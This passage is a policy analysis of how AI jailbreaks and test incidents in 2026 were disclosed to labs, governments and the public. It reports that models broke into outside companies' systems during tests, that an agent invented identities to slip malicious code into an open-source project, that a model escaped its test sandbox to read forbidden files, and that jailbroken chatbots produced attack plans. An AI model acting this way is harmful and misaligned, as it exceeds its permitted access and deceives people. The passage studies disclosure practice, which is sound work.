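A written agreement would be stronger, but how much stronger would depend on who signed it. CAISI could promise in good faith to respect an embargo, but it can't bind the Commerce Secretary, who oversees it, or the NSA, which was pressing for controls before Fable came out. The president could issue an order that covers every agency, but could also withdraw it at any time.

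That leaves Congress, which could pass a law barring the government from restricting a model because of a jailbreak until CAISI has reproduced the result and the lab has had a fixed time to respond. As Knight describes it, the House bill covers standards and a database but doesn't limit what agencies may do with a report.

Any such law would need an exception for emergencies, since no government will agree to wait while attackers shut down a power grid. Officials would probably have claimed the exception in June. If the law also required them to give written reasons, the lab would at least learn what it had to fix, and a court could later judge whether there had been an emergency.

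### What other labs adopted

In early August, OpenAI and Anthropic were still the only leading labs with any concrete route for reporting jailbreaks, according to Barton-Cooper and Gleave. The two had asked for channels that stay open all year and for a narrower NDA. OpenAI's biology bounty, permanent since July, meets only the first request.

The rest of the industry isn't clearly ahead. Piao, Li and Woods (2025), in *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, examined the disclosure policies of 264 AI vendors. According to a summary by Longpre and colleagues, many vendors had no clearly defined channel for reports, and others accepted only narrow categories of security flaw.

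Anthropic's open terms are therefore less useful when a jailbreak also works on OpenAI's models. A tester whose cyber jailbreak worked on both Fable 5 and an OpenAI model could report it to Anthropic without an NDA and was free to tell OpenAI too, but OpenAI had no programme that would accept it on the same terms.

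## July to November 2026: later findings and who was told first

OpenAI had no open programme for cyber jailbreaks that summer, but UK government testers were already finding them in its new flagship model, GPT-5.6 Sol. Three other findings became public by November. Models from four labs had broken into real companies during a contractor's tests, a security firm had jailbroken two Chinese models, and auditors working for the US Congress had got attack plans out of four popular chatbots. The finders told labs, governments and the public in different orders and at different speeds.

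### UK AISI's jailbreaks of GPT-5.6 Sol

In late June, OpenAI offered GPT-5.6 Sol to a small group of vetted partners. It kept the group small at the US government's request, Mascellino (2026) reported in *OpenAI Reveals GPT-5.6 Sol Cybersecurity Model, Restricts Early Access*. OpenAI planned to open the model to ordinary users within weeks, according to Help Net Security's *GPT-5.6 gets better at cybersecurity* (2026).

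UK AISI tested Sol's safeguards before the launch. Penligent's *GPT-5.6 SOL Jailbreaks and Agentic Cyber Risk* summarises OpenAI's account of the tests in its system card, the document in which a lab describes a model's abilities, tests and safeguards. UK AISI found universal jailbreaks for cyberattacks in every round of testing, some of them within hours. The jailbreaks kept working through long tasks in which the model used software tools to look for flaws and develop exploits. They also didn't seem to lower the model's scores on public hacking benchmarks. If that is right, they would probably get the top score for capability gain on the Frontier Model Forum's later scale.

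So a government body learned of these jailbreaks first, then OpenAI, then the public. UK AISI evidently gave OpenAI the details, because OpenAI says it reproduced and mitigated the specific attacks. It isn't clear how long that took, or whether US officials knew of the British results when they asked for a small preview.

OpenAI had also run its own automated search for universal jailbreaks, using more than 700,000 hours of chip time, equivalent to running a single A100 chip for about 80 years. It reports that Sol's cyber safeguards block roughly ten times more potentially harmful activity than those of earlier models. UK AISI still got past them and found something in every round, so the repairs between rounds probably blocked particular attacks without fixing the underlying weakness. OpenAI says it will keep searching while the model is in use, and will reproduce, mitigate and retest jailbreaks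 as they are reported.

In their article of 3 August, Barton-Cooper and Gleave mention a universal jailbreak that got Sol to help with cyberattacks. They don't say who found it. They probably mean UK AISI's work, but they could mean a later discovery by someone else, in which case it's unclear how OpenAI heard of it.

The US government treated Sol much more gently than it had treated Fable 5 after Amazon's narrower finding. One possible reason is that Sol was less dangerous. In OpenAI's tests, it could find flaws and parts of exploits but couldn't carry out a complete attack alone. The security firm Irregular found it only slightly better at hacking than GPT-5.5. Another is that officials had already got their restriction before the public launch, when ordinary customers had no access to lose. The published evidence doesn't show how much each reason mattered.

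### Irregular and the four labs

Irregular also tested models for other labs, and in May 2026 some of those tests went wrong. Models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google broke into computer systems that belonged to outside companies. Google's Gemini got into three of them. Constantin (2026), in *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart*, sets out the sequence:

- May: the models break into the outside systems.
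- Late July: Irregular tells the labs.
- August: The Next Web, which also published Constantin's article, reports that a single testing company was behind the incidents at OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta.
- 18 September: Bloomberg reports that Google has confirmed its own case. Irregular then says that all four labs' breaches were part of the same issue.

Constantin counts about seven weeks between the first lab's disclosure and the last, so the first came around the end of July, within days of Irregular's notice.

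The models were supposed to attack, and nobody had jailbroken them. The failure was in how the test environment was isolated. OpenAI blamed a misunderstanding with Irregular that left the test systems connected to the live internet, although the models had been told they were in a simulation. Irregular was therefore reporting a problem it had helped to cause, and it had more to lose from speaking up than a tester who finds someone else's mistake.

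About two months passed between the breaches and the notice. Irregular may have spotted the breaches in May and waited to report them, or it may have missed them until July. Help Net Security reported on Irregular's evaluation of Sol in late June, so OpenAI was still using Irregular's results during the gap. If Irregular knew about the breaches by then, it was keeping something important from a client. The companies whose systems the models had entered needed the warning most urgently, to check what an intruder had changed, but it's unclear who warned them or when.

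The separate announcements also misled people. At first readers could reasonably think that several labs had independently lost control of their models, and Irregular didn't confirm until September that the cases were one issue. Constantin argues that several independent failures would reveal something about what models can do, whereas one badly configured test reveals a problem with managing suppliers. That is mostly right, though the test also showed that models can break into real companies when someone's mistake gives them the chance. A joint advisory, like CERT/CC's of April 2025, would have given readers the correct count from the start.

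It is also unclear when any government learned of the cases. Officials could have learned of at least one from the first lab's public disclosure at the end of July, but they may not have known then that the same test had gone wrong for three other labs. CAISI and UK AISI had working relationships with OpenAI and Anthropic, and either lab could have told them earlier.

Irregular's contracts with the labs aren't public, though labs normally require contractors to sign an NDA. Irregular described the whole problem on the record only after the fourth lab had confirmed its part, as one would expect if its contracts forbade it to name clients. But a company that depends on a handful of labs for work might stay quiet about them even if no contract required it. Irregular's contracts could also, like the bounty NDAs, have stopped it from telling one client about another's case.

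### Mindgard and Moonshot's Kimi models

In July, Mindgard, a company that tests the security of AI systems, jailbroke two models from the Chinese lab Moonshot, Kimi K2.6 and K3 Swarm, and got them to discuss subjects including biological weapons. Mindgard had no trouble getting permission to speak, but it did have trouble getting an answer. Its founder, Peter Garraghan, told the BBC that once the jailbreak worked, the model would talk about anything and volunteer advice on other dangerous subjects. *Cercetătorii au convins un IA chinez să le explice cum se fabrică*, a report by the Romanian broadcaster Știrile ProTV, relays the interview and gives the dates.

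Mindgard emailed Moonshot on 27 July and wrote again about a week later. It described the problem in a blog post on 12 September. Mindgard says Moonshot got in touch only after the BBC asked the lab for comment. The story was in the international press by 30 September, when bdnews24 published *Chinese AI Kimi gives bioweapons advice after researchers crack its safety limits* (2026).

Mindgard published 47 days after its first email. CERT/CC's usual limit is 45 days, so Mindgard gave Moonshot a normal amount of time by software standards. Garraghan defended the blog post by saying that he had warned the lab beforehand and left out the essential details of the method.

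Moonshot told the BBC that it valued outside contributions and was discussing the results with Mindgard. It also showed the BBC part of an email in which it asked Mindgard for more information and said that its model generally refused such requests at a high rate in internal tests. That doesn't refute the report, because a model with a high refusal rate can still have a serious jailbreak.

Mindgard didn't show that Kimi's dangerous answers would work in practice. It was confident, though, that attackers could use a jailbroken K2.6 to run code on the model's computing resources and connect to the internet, which could make it a base for cyberattacks. The claim that Moonshot ignored two emails comes from Mindgard, which sells security testing and gains from publicity.

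The 47 days may also have protected fewer people than they would have with a model from OpenAI or Anthropic. Moonshot launched K3 on 16 July and planned to release its weights by 27 July, according to the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). Mindgard sent its first email on 27 July. Once people have downloaded a model's weights, the lab can't update their copies or see what they do with them. If K3 Swarm runs on those weights, a fix by Moonshot would have covered only its own service and future versions. Companies that host copies of the model would also have needed a warning.

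Știrile ProTV's account gives no sign that Mindgard told a government, though Mindgard may have done so. UK AISI and CAISI were studying K3 at the time, but they were assessing its cyber capabilities, separately from Mindgard. Either institute could have used Mindgard's report, since both already had the model running. Neither could have done much to make a lab in China reply, though a journalist's call apparently did get a reply.

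### The congressional audit of four chatbots

GAO found its jailbreaks without telling the labs it was looking for them. Senator Maggie Hassan had asked it to examine how people could misuse commercial AI to threaten national security and the economy. The audit ran from December 2025 to October 2026, with testing in spring, according to WFTV's *Senator vows AI hearings after watchdog gets platforms to plan terrorist attacks* (2026). Hindustan Times' *ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok fail US safety tests* (2026) dates the tests to May, citing The Independent.

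GAO used survey and web-traffic data to pick the four most popular chatbots in the United States: ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok. It randomly assigned two to a scenario in which the user wanted to kill many people with a bomb, and the other two to one in which the user wanted to attack the electrical grid. *AI Safety Can Be Lied To* (Brinsa, 2026) describes the rest of the design. Investigators opened ordinary accounts and posed as people who knew little about AI. They began with prompts prepared from published research, which failed on all four chatbots. They then improvised, using widely known ways around safeguards. They would stop when a chatbot gave them potentially feasible information, or after 24 working hours without it.

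Each chatbot took less than 12 hours, but press accounts don't give a separate time for each one. MeriTalk reported that GAO said the time could vary with the subject and the user's experience.

#### What the chatbots produced

GAO labelled the chatbots A to D without revealing which was which. All four suggested targets in major US cities and three suggested when to attack, according to FedScoop's *Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, and Grok produced viable terror plans in test* (2026). Investigators took the plans to experts, including a bomb squad commander, and visited some of the places named, but didn't build anything. GAO called the plans largely viable, meaning that someone could probably carry them out, not that the attack would succeed.

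One of the two bomb plans contained an error, although Kevin Walsh, who directs GAO's technology audits, said that both were "free of hallucinations", according to Cybernews' *Government investigators got four AI chatbots to plan terror attacks in hours*. One chatbot proposed a date on which the targeted event wasn't taking place, as IBTimes UK reported in *US Watchdog Got Four Popular AI Chatbots To Help Plan Terror Attacks* (2026). FedScoop counted two plans with exact dates, and both were bomb plans, according to Homeland Security News Wire's *A Weak First Lock* (2026), so the wrong date was in one of them. Walsh may have been talking only about the device instructions, which the commander had checked.

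The audit shows that the safeguards failed, but it also leaves unclear how much the chatbots helped the investigators. The investigators put the plans together from the chatbots' answers, outside sources and their own experience, and OpenAI complained that the report didn't always make clear which source each part came from. Anthropic asked whether the chatbots had given the investigators any advantage over an ordinary internet search. GAO agreed that a controlled comparison would be useful but said that measuring any gain in speed was outside the scope of its work.

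#### What the labs heard, and what they replied

Some labs may have noticed that something was wrong. One suspended an investigator's account after the testing had ended, and two others removed parts of the chat histories the next day. GAO couldn't tell whether safeguards or errors had caused the removals.

Anthropic, Google and OpenAI knew about the audit by October, when they wrote the letters that GAO printed with its report. It's unclear when GAO first told them. If the tests took place in May, the labs could have gone up to five months without knowing.

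The companies also don't seem to have had equally good information, which matters because a lab will struggle to fix a jailbreak it can't reproduce. Walsh said GAO discussed more than 300 prompts with one company. This was probably OpenAI, which reviewed 325 of ChatGPT's responses. According to Scripps News' *Generative AI can plan attacks, according to government report*, Anthropic was still asking for more detail in October "so that we can reproduce the results".

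OpenAI found that only three of the 325 responses, less than 1%, fell short of its current policies. Yet GAO got information from ChatGPT that GAO judged usable in an attack. Both findings can be true because someone can assemble a harmful plan from answers that each look acceptable. Brinsa makes this point to criticize safety reviews that count refusals. UK AISI's definition of a universal jailbreak avoids the problem because it covers the whole process.

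OpenAI then replayed the requests on its newer model, GPT-6 Astra, and reported more refusals and safer alternatives. Nobody outside the company has verified this. A replay is also an easier test than the original, because GAO's investigators had adapted their follow-up questions to each answer and would have tried something else when Astra refused.

The other replies were similar. Google said that GAO had tested earlier models, and SpaceXAI said that it had improved every layer of its technology since the tests. Anthropic didn't dispute that a determined tester can get harmful content out of an AI system, but it pointed out that GAO had run too few trials to reach statistical significance or to compare chatbots, and GAO agreed. An OpenAI spokesperson called the findings "concerning" but stressed that they came from an older version of ChatGPT, according to Tom's Guide's *US senator readies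 AI safety hearings* (2026).

GAO had tested Claude 4, Grok 4, Gemini 3 Flash and models from the GPT-5 series. These models were out of date by the time the report came out, partly because so much time had passed since the tests. Only a repeat of the audit could show whether their successors do better.

GAO dated the report 16 October and released it on 18 November. It withheld the prompts and the names behind the letters. Walsh told Cybernews that the office had debated whether to release the research and had decided that staying quiet would mean ignoring the problem. Hassan, who will chair the Senate's homeland security committee from January, promised an early hearing on AI. Homeland Security News Wire reports that she also raised the possibility of mandatory testing before release.

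GAO had a good reason to keep the tests secret while they were running, because a lab that knew about them could have given the test accounts special treatment. That reason no longer applied once the tests ended. GAO could have sent each lab the test conversations with its own models that week and still published the same results in November.

### Comparing the four cases

| Case | Finder | Order in which they learned | Time | Response |
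|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | UK AISI | UK government, OpenAI, public | Some jailbreaks found within hours; repair time unknown | OpenAI mitigated the attacks it had reproduced |
| Breaches during tests | Irregular, a contractor | Labs, then the public in stages; notice to governments unknown | About two months from breach to notice, then about seven weeks from first to last disclosure | Four separate disclosures |
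| Kimi K2.6 and K3 Swarm | Mindgard, a security firm | Moonshot, public; no notice to a government reported | 47 days from first email to publication | Moonshot made contact after the BBC asked |
| Four chatbots | GAO | Congress's auditors, labs, public | Under 12 hours per chatbot; about six months from test to publication | Labs cited newer safeguards; a senator planned a hearing |

Four cases can't establish which order of disclosure works best, and these four are especially hard to compare because the finders had different powers and access, and one of the problems wasn't a jailbreak. The best order may also depend on the goal, such as repairing the problem quickly, preventing leaks, or giving the public an accurate account.

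A working relationship between the finder and the lab's engineers probably explains more of the difference between these cases than the order of notice does. With both Sol and the four chatbots, a government body knew first, then the labs, then the public. But UK AISI gave its findings to engineers who could reproduce them and work on repairs before launch, while GAO wrote a report for Congress and left Anthropic asking for details months later. Irregular and Mindgard both went to the labs first, as far as anyone has reported, and their cases differ just as much. One of Irregular's clients went public within days, while Moonshot didn't answer two emails from Mindgard.

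Even that is only a guess, because these are cases that somebody chose to publish. There may be no news story if a tester privately emails a lab and the lab quickly fixes the jailbreak, and there won't be one if an intelligence agency receives a report and keeps the technique for itself. Nobody can work out from the Kimi case how often labs ignore emails from testers.

Sol and the four chatbots show that a government can learn of serious jailbreaks in leading American models and leave them on the market, unlike Fable 5, which it effectively ordered off the market in June. Mindgard's experience shows that a tester can follow the usual steps for reporting a software flaw and still hear nothing until a reporter calls. But no finder in the four cases is known to have told a lab and a government at the same time, so the arrangement that Barton-Cooper and Gleave recommend remains untested.

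## What government reporting has done to trust between labs and testers

After the US government forced Fable 5 offline over a jailbreak that Amazon had reported, security experts warned that labs would become more guarded. Whether they have depends on what trust between them and testers means. Here it means that each can predict what the other will do with a finding, and both can predict what a government will do with it. Anyone with the right records can check whether these predictions hold.

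| Who expects it | What they expect | What to check |
|---|---|---|
| The lab, of the tester | The tester keeps to the agreed order of disclosure and keeps the details confidential | The dates of each report, the contract, and any leaks |
| The tester, of the lab | The lab acts on the finding, doesn't retaliate, and doesn't bury it | Repair times, the tester's later access, and what the lab publishes |
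| Both, of the government | Officials assess the finding before they act on it | Whether an independent test came before the restriction |

By these standards, Amazon did little wrong in June, as far as anyone has reported. It kept the technique from the public, and no published contract specifies whom it had to tell first. Anthropic repaired the flaw, and nobody has reported that it punished Amazon. The government did worse, because no account describes an independent test of the jailbreak before the Commerce Department imposed the controls. A lab that trusts its testers completely could therefore still hesitate to give them access, because it doesn't trust officials to react sensibly to the testers' findings.

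### Why reports might make labs restrict access

The argument that government reporting damages outside testing has four premises:

1. Testers sometimes take their findings to a government.
2. Officials may suspend a model over a minor finding, before the lab can fix it.
3. A suspension can cost the lab more than it gains from the testing.
4. By giving outsiders less access, the lab makes a suspension less likely.

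If all four are true, a lab that looks after its own interests will let fewer people in.

Testers do go to governments. Amazon did, and UK AISI is part of one. But the claim that officials may suspend a model over a minor finding rests on a single case, which involved a company that had been quarrelling with the administration for months. UK AISI had earlier found partial jailbreaks of the same model, and Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 included them from launch day. Officials imposed no controls until after Amazon's chief executive had spoken to the Treasury Secretary. Labs may therefore have more to fear from a well-connected tester when relations with the government are bad than from findings in general.

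Whether a suspension costs more than testing is worth depends on the numbers.

### A worked example

The figures in this example are invented. A lab is deciding whether to give an outside tester a model before its release. Let p be the chance that the tester finds a serious flaw the lab would have missed, and B the loss the lab avoids by fixing it in time. Let q be the chance that a minor finding leads a government to suspend the model, and L the cost of the suspension. On average, early access gains the lab pB and costs it qL, so it pays if

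pB > qL

Suppose p = 0.1, B = $100 million and L = $200 million. The expected gain from granting access is 0.1 × $100 million = $10 million, and the expected cost is q × $200 million, so the lab breaks even when q = 0.05. If the lab puts the chance of a suspension at 2%, the expected cost is $4 million and it should grant access. At 10%, the expected cost is $20 million and it should refuse. A lab can therefore have reason to refuse access even when it considers a suspension quite unlikely.

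B includes only the lab's own losses, but a serious flaw could also hurt a bank or a hospital that has no contract with the lab. If the total harm were 400 and L stayed the same, the break-even point would rise to q = 0.2. Customers also lose from a suspension, so L should rise too, though probably by less than B if the flaw could help someone attack a power grid. A lab that considers only its own losses may turn away testers whom everyone else would want it to admit.

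The main objection to the argument is to its last premise, because refusing early access doesn't stop anyone from testing a released model. Amazon found its jailbreak in the public version of Fable 5, which it needed no special permission to test. The lab should therefore count only the risk that early access adds. Suppose the chance of a suspension is 4% without early access and 6% with it. Early access then adds 2 percentage points of risk, an expected loss of 4, and brings a gain of 10. The lab should grant it even though 6% is above the break-even point.

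Early access may even reduce the risk of a suspension, because the lab can fix what the tester finds before any customer has the model. If officials still object, they can delay the launch, which probably harms the lab less than withdrawing a product people already use.

This objection is weaker for models that never go on general sale. Only approved organisations can use Mythos 5, so a tester can't test it if Anthropic denies them access. Early access can also teach a tester what to look for later, as Project Glasswing may have taught Amazon.

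Labs can also change which testers get access without reducing how many do. A contractor whose NDA forbids it to tell a government anything may find nearly as many flaws as a government institute and be much less likely to set off a suspension. If labs have become more guarded, they might have as many testers as before but fewer who answer to a government.

Labs can't easily stop outside testing altogether. Anthropic, for example, uses outside evaluators as part of its Frontier Compliance Framework. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5, the company uses this framework to comply with California's law on frontier AI and the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models.

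### Why reports might make labs listen

Barton-Cooper and Gleave want NDAs to include an exception that lets testers report jailbreaks to governments. One argument for the exception is that it would give testers leverage. A lab loses very little today if it ignores a tester's email. Ignoring her would be risky if she could send the same email to an official who would then ask the lab about it. She may never need to contact the official, as long as the lab believes she might.

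Testers who can't report to a government can pressure a lab mainly by threatening to publish, and publishing also helps attackers. Barton-Cooper and Gleave point to an independent researcher who recently published six flaws in Microsoft's products. They treat the case as a warning that excessive legal threats or broken promises can drive researchers to publish before there is a fix. A private report to a government puts pressure on the lab without making the flaw public.

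Some evidence suggests that outside pressure works. Moonshot answered the security firm Mindgard only after the BBC called, though that pressure came from a journalist, not a government. Anthropic announced its cyber programme, which has no NDA, on the day the government lifted the export controls, but kept the NDA for biology. The cyber programme is the clearest gain for testers since June, but it followed an actual suspension, so it doesn't show that the possibility of a report would have had the same effect.

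People who report jailbreaks also have unequal leverage. Amazon's chief executive can talk to the Treasury Secretary, while a student may only be able to submit CISA's intake form. If a contractor such as Irregular, which tests for several leading labs, reported one of them, the others might stop hiring it.

A government that overreacts also weakens testers' leverage, because a tester who wants a lab to retrain a classifier doesn't usually want the model withdrawn from every customer. Herrera and Nolan report that some Amazon employees regretted never getting to use Fable 5. A researcher who relies on a model to repair old code might keep quiet about a jailbreak if she thought officials would take the model away. The officials' attack on Katie Moussouris's politics is also likely to discourage other experts from giving an opinion.

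So the two arguments conflict less than they seem to. Reliably checking a finding and giving the lab time to respond before officials act on it would give labs less reason to keep testers out and testers less reason to fear the consequences of reporting.

### Anthropic's system cards before and after

System cards are the best public record of which outside testers get access to a lab's models. Anthropic published the card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 three days before the suspension and the card for Opus 5 six weeks after it.

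| What outsiders tested | Fable 5 and Mythos 5, 9 June | Opus 5, 24 July |
|---|---|---|
| Ability to carry out cyberattacks | UK AISI | UK AISI |
| Cyber safeguards: government testers | UK AISI, on the final launch version | None listed |
| Cyber safeguards: contractors and partners | Trajectory Labs, 10a Labs, ALICE and an unnamed partner | Trajectory Labs, 10a Labs and Gray Swan |
| Cyber safeguards: bounty | About 100,000 public attempts and 2,000 private submissions, run with Gray Swan | None listed |
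| Ability to automate AI research | METR, a research organisation that measures AI abilities | None listed |

UK AISI is not listed among the testers of Opus 5's safeguards, though the paid contractors still are. The deterrence argument would predict this change, but there is also a more ordinary explanation. Opus 5 is not more capable overall than Fable 5, and Anthropic says it may skip some of its most laborious investigations for models that don't push the frontier. Opus 5's safeguards also closely follow Fable 5's, which UK AISI had already attacked.

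Anthropic still seems willing to let outsiders test its models. Trajectory Labs spent about 100 hours attacking the safeguards on Opus 5 and completed one of the example tasks. 10a Labs spent about 16 hours and completed none, compared with about 20 unsuccessful hours on the earlier safeguards. UK AISI still received early versions of Opus 5, and Anthropic published its conclusions word for word. UK AISI found Opus 5 and Mythos similarly capable of attacking small, weakly protected company networks once inside, which weighs against the idea that Opus 5 is much safer.

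Testers' access was already limited before June, and any comparison with the months after should account for that. Most of the contractors in the June card tested a version of Opus 4.8 with safeguards like Fable's, not Fable itself. Bounty participants couldn't use the programming interface, which ruled out highly automated attacks, and couldn't rewind a conversation after a block. Anthropic lists these restrictions as reasons for caution about the results.

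### Mythos 5.1 and the British testers

The clearest loss of access came in September. *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* (Ticong, 2026) relays a Financial Times report that Anthropic had declined to let UK AISI test Mythos 5.1 before its release. People familiar with the matter said the decision had caused concern in the British government. The Cabinet Office said UK AISI "continues to collaborate closely" with companies including Anthropic. Neither side said the relationship was over, or whether UK AISI would get the model later.

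This matters more than a gap in the Opus 5 card, because UK AISI can't test Mythos 5.1 as a customer. Only selected US organisations can use it. The public can use Fable 5.1, which runs on the same underlying model but blocks the most sensitive work.

Neither the company nor the institute has given a reason. One possible reason is an accident during testing. Weeks before the release, UK AISI reported that models in its cyber tests had taken 19 unauthorised actions in 10 of 122 runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of those actions. One agent tried to plant malicious code in a real open-source project and invented identities to persuade a maintainer to accept it. A person rejected the code, and investigators found no real-world harm. UK AISI had deliberately given the models internet access and switched off the labs' cyber safeguards. Anthropic then paused some external cyber evaluations and tightened its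 containment and monitoring. It may have kept Mythos 5.1 back because it no longer considered such tests safe.

Nationality is another possible reason, since Anthropic had promised American officials more early access in June and was still limiting Mythos to US organisations. Ticong objects that UK AISI was allowed to test Mythos 5 even though that model was also restricted to US organisations. The objection isn't conclusive, because UK AISI received early versions of Mythos 5 before the launch on 9 June, when no export controls applied.

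Retaliation would damage trust more than any other explanation, but no published evidence shows that Anthropic was punishing UK AISI or anyone else. UK AISI had published awkward findings about Anthropic's models twice in one summer. However, Anthropic published the June finding itself, and the July card still contains UK AISI's work. If Anthropic was punishing UK AISI, it was probably for the August incident and not for reporting jailbreaks.

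Anthropic found severely harmful actions in about 30% of simulation runs with Mythos 5.1, down from roughly 80% with Mythos 5, but warned that the test doesn't predict real-world behaviour. UK AISI couldn't check that improvement before launch, so readers have to rely more on Anthropic's own figures.

In its September system card, Anthropic reports that an external partner testing Mythos 5.1 saw the model exploit a flaw in its test environment to read files it wasn't supposed to reach. Anthropic rated the incident as low severity but still published it.

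### OpenAI kept its government testers

OpenAI does not seem to have become more careful about government testers after Fable's suspension, which suggests that the suspension did not frighten the whole industry. In April, OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.5 listed CAISI, UK AISI and Irregular as outside evaluators of the model's cyber abilities. UK AISI then attacked the safeguards on GPT-5.6 Sol before its launch, although some of that testing may have taken place before Fable's suspension.

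GPT-6 Astra followed in September. According to The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026), UK AISI examined a pre-release version with OpenAI's cyber classifiers switched off, which is access that ordinary customers don't get. OpenAI was evidently still giving a foreign government's testers close access to its strongest model three months after the export controls.

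OpenAI had better relations with the administration than Anthropic did, so it may have expected a milder reaction to anything the testers found. Even so, its behaviour is evidence against a general retreat from government testing.

### What commentators predicted

In June, cybersecurity experts told Axios that labs afraid of punishment might remove abilities that defenders rely on. The evidence for this is mixed. Anthropic's new classifier for Fable 5 blocked more harmless coding, but Opus 5, released in July, lets every user search source code for security flaws. Anthropic blocks such searches mainly in compiled programs, where attackers are more likely to need them. So six weeks after the suspension, Anthropic was selling a model designed to accept the request that Fable had refused when Amazon's researchers first made it. Opus 5 is much worse than Mythos 5 at turning flaws into attacks,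 which probably made the decision to allow these searches easier.

Moussouris wrote that no new frontier models could be developed or released "if this is the administration's best take". Anthropic warned that applying the same standard to every lab would essentially halt new releases. Neither prediction got a fair test, because officials lifted the controls after 18 days and never applied that standard across the industry. OpenAI and Anthropic had both released stronger models by September.

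None of these predictions was about testers losing access, and the evidence on lost access is thin. It consists of system cards, press reports and the views of two testers who are campaigning for reform. It includes no survey of testers and no study designed to compare access before and after June. Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* compares the June card's transparency with that of four earlier Anthropic cards and cards from OpenAI and Google. That comparison could serve as a baseline, but it can't measure what changed later. A survey would also have trouble getting answers from testers who lost contracts, since they may still be bound by the NDAs.

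Barton-Cooper and Gleave wrote in August, after the controls had ended, and don't report that any lab cut their access because of the controls. They complain about severity disputes and unanswered emails, but those problems existed before June.

### Amazon and the contracts

Amazon and Anthropic kept working together. Anthropic says the two companies and the government reviewed the report and its evidence closely during the suspension, and Amazon then helped draft the severity scale. Anthropic also promised to bring Fable back to Amazon's cloud as quickly as possible. Nobody has reported that Amazon lost early access to Anthropic's models.

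This is weak evidence about how a lab would treat anyone else. Amazon has invested billions of dollars in Anthropic and runs Anthropic's models, so Anthropic could hardly drop it the way it might drop a firm that spends 16 hours testing a classifier. The two companies could also cooperate without much trust, because a break would harm both of them too much.

Labs' published terms offer little evidence that they tightened contracts after June. Anthropic relaxed its Glasswing terms in May and then opened the cyber programme without an NDA. OpenAI kept its biology NDA much as it was. But most contracts between labs and testers are private, and a lab could add a clause against reporting to governments without anyone outside noticing. Public requests from testers to remove such clauses from new contracts would be better evidence of a change than anything in the system cards.

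### Evaluators and auditors inside the labs

In September the labs promised outsiders more access. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Dario Amodei committed Anthropic to embedding evaluators from outside organisations in the company. Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same, according to Yeni Şafak's *Top AI leaders back Amodei's call to slow frontier development* (2026).

An evaluator embedded in a lab could see things that a tester of the finished product can't. *'We can't trust them completely'* (Gioino, 2026) reports that Alan Chan of the think tank GovAI said in a briefing that labs run models internally before much safety testing and without all their safeguards. The tests that labs publish may therefore not reflect how they use the models internally. Anthropic acknowledged in July that Claude models had been running without the usual monitoring and classifiers when they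 broke into three companies during tests. Chan's distrust of the labs' assurances evidently hadn't stopped him from working with their staff, since he had just published a paper with OpenAI's chief scientist and a co-founder of Anthropic.

The pledges are weak evidence against the idea that labs shut outsiders out because of what happened in June. They came after a summer in which models from both companies had broken into other companies' systems, and the labs needed to reassure people about that. The pledges are also only promises, so better evidence would be an evaluator who publishes something a lab would have preferred to keep quiet and is still allowed to work there the next month.

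The White House accord of 29 September calls for internal controls, a board committee and an external auditor, according to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). The accord is voluntary, and six companies signed it, including Anthropic and OpenAI. An auditor usually checks whether a company follows its own procedures. That could include whether staff answered jailbreak reports and how long repairs took, which testers can't check for themselves. It wouldn't necessarily include looking for new jailbreaks.

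An auditor or embedded evaluator who may report only to the lab's management can improve the model but gives other testers no leverage. If she may also report to a government, the lab will want to know which office she would contact and whether that office has to test her finding before it acts. A lab that can't get an answer has a reason to choose evaluators who have agreed not to report outside the lab.
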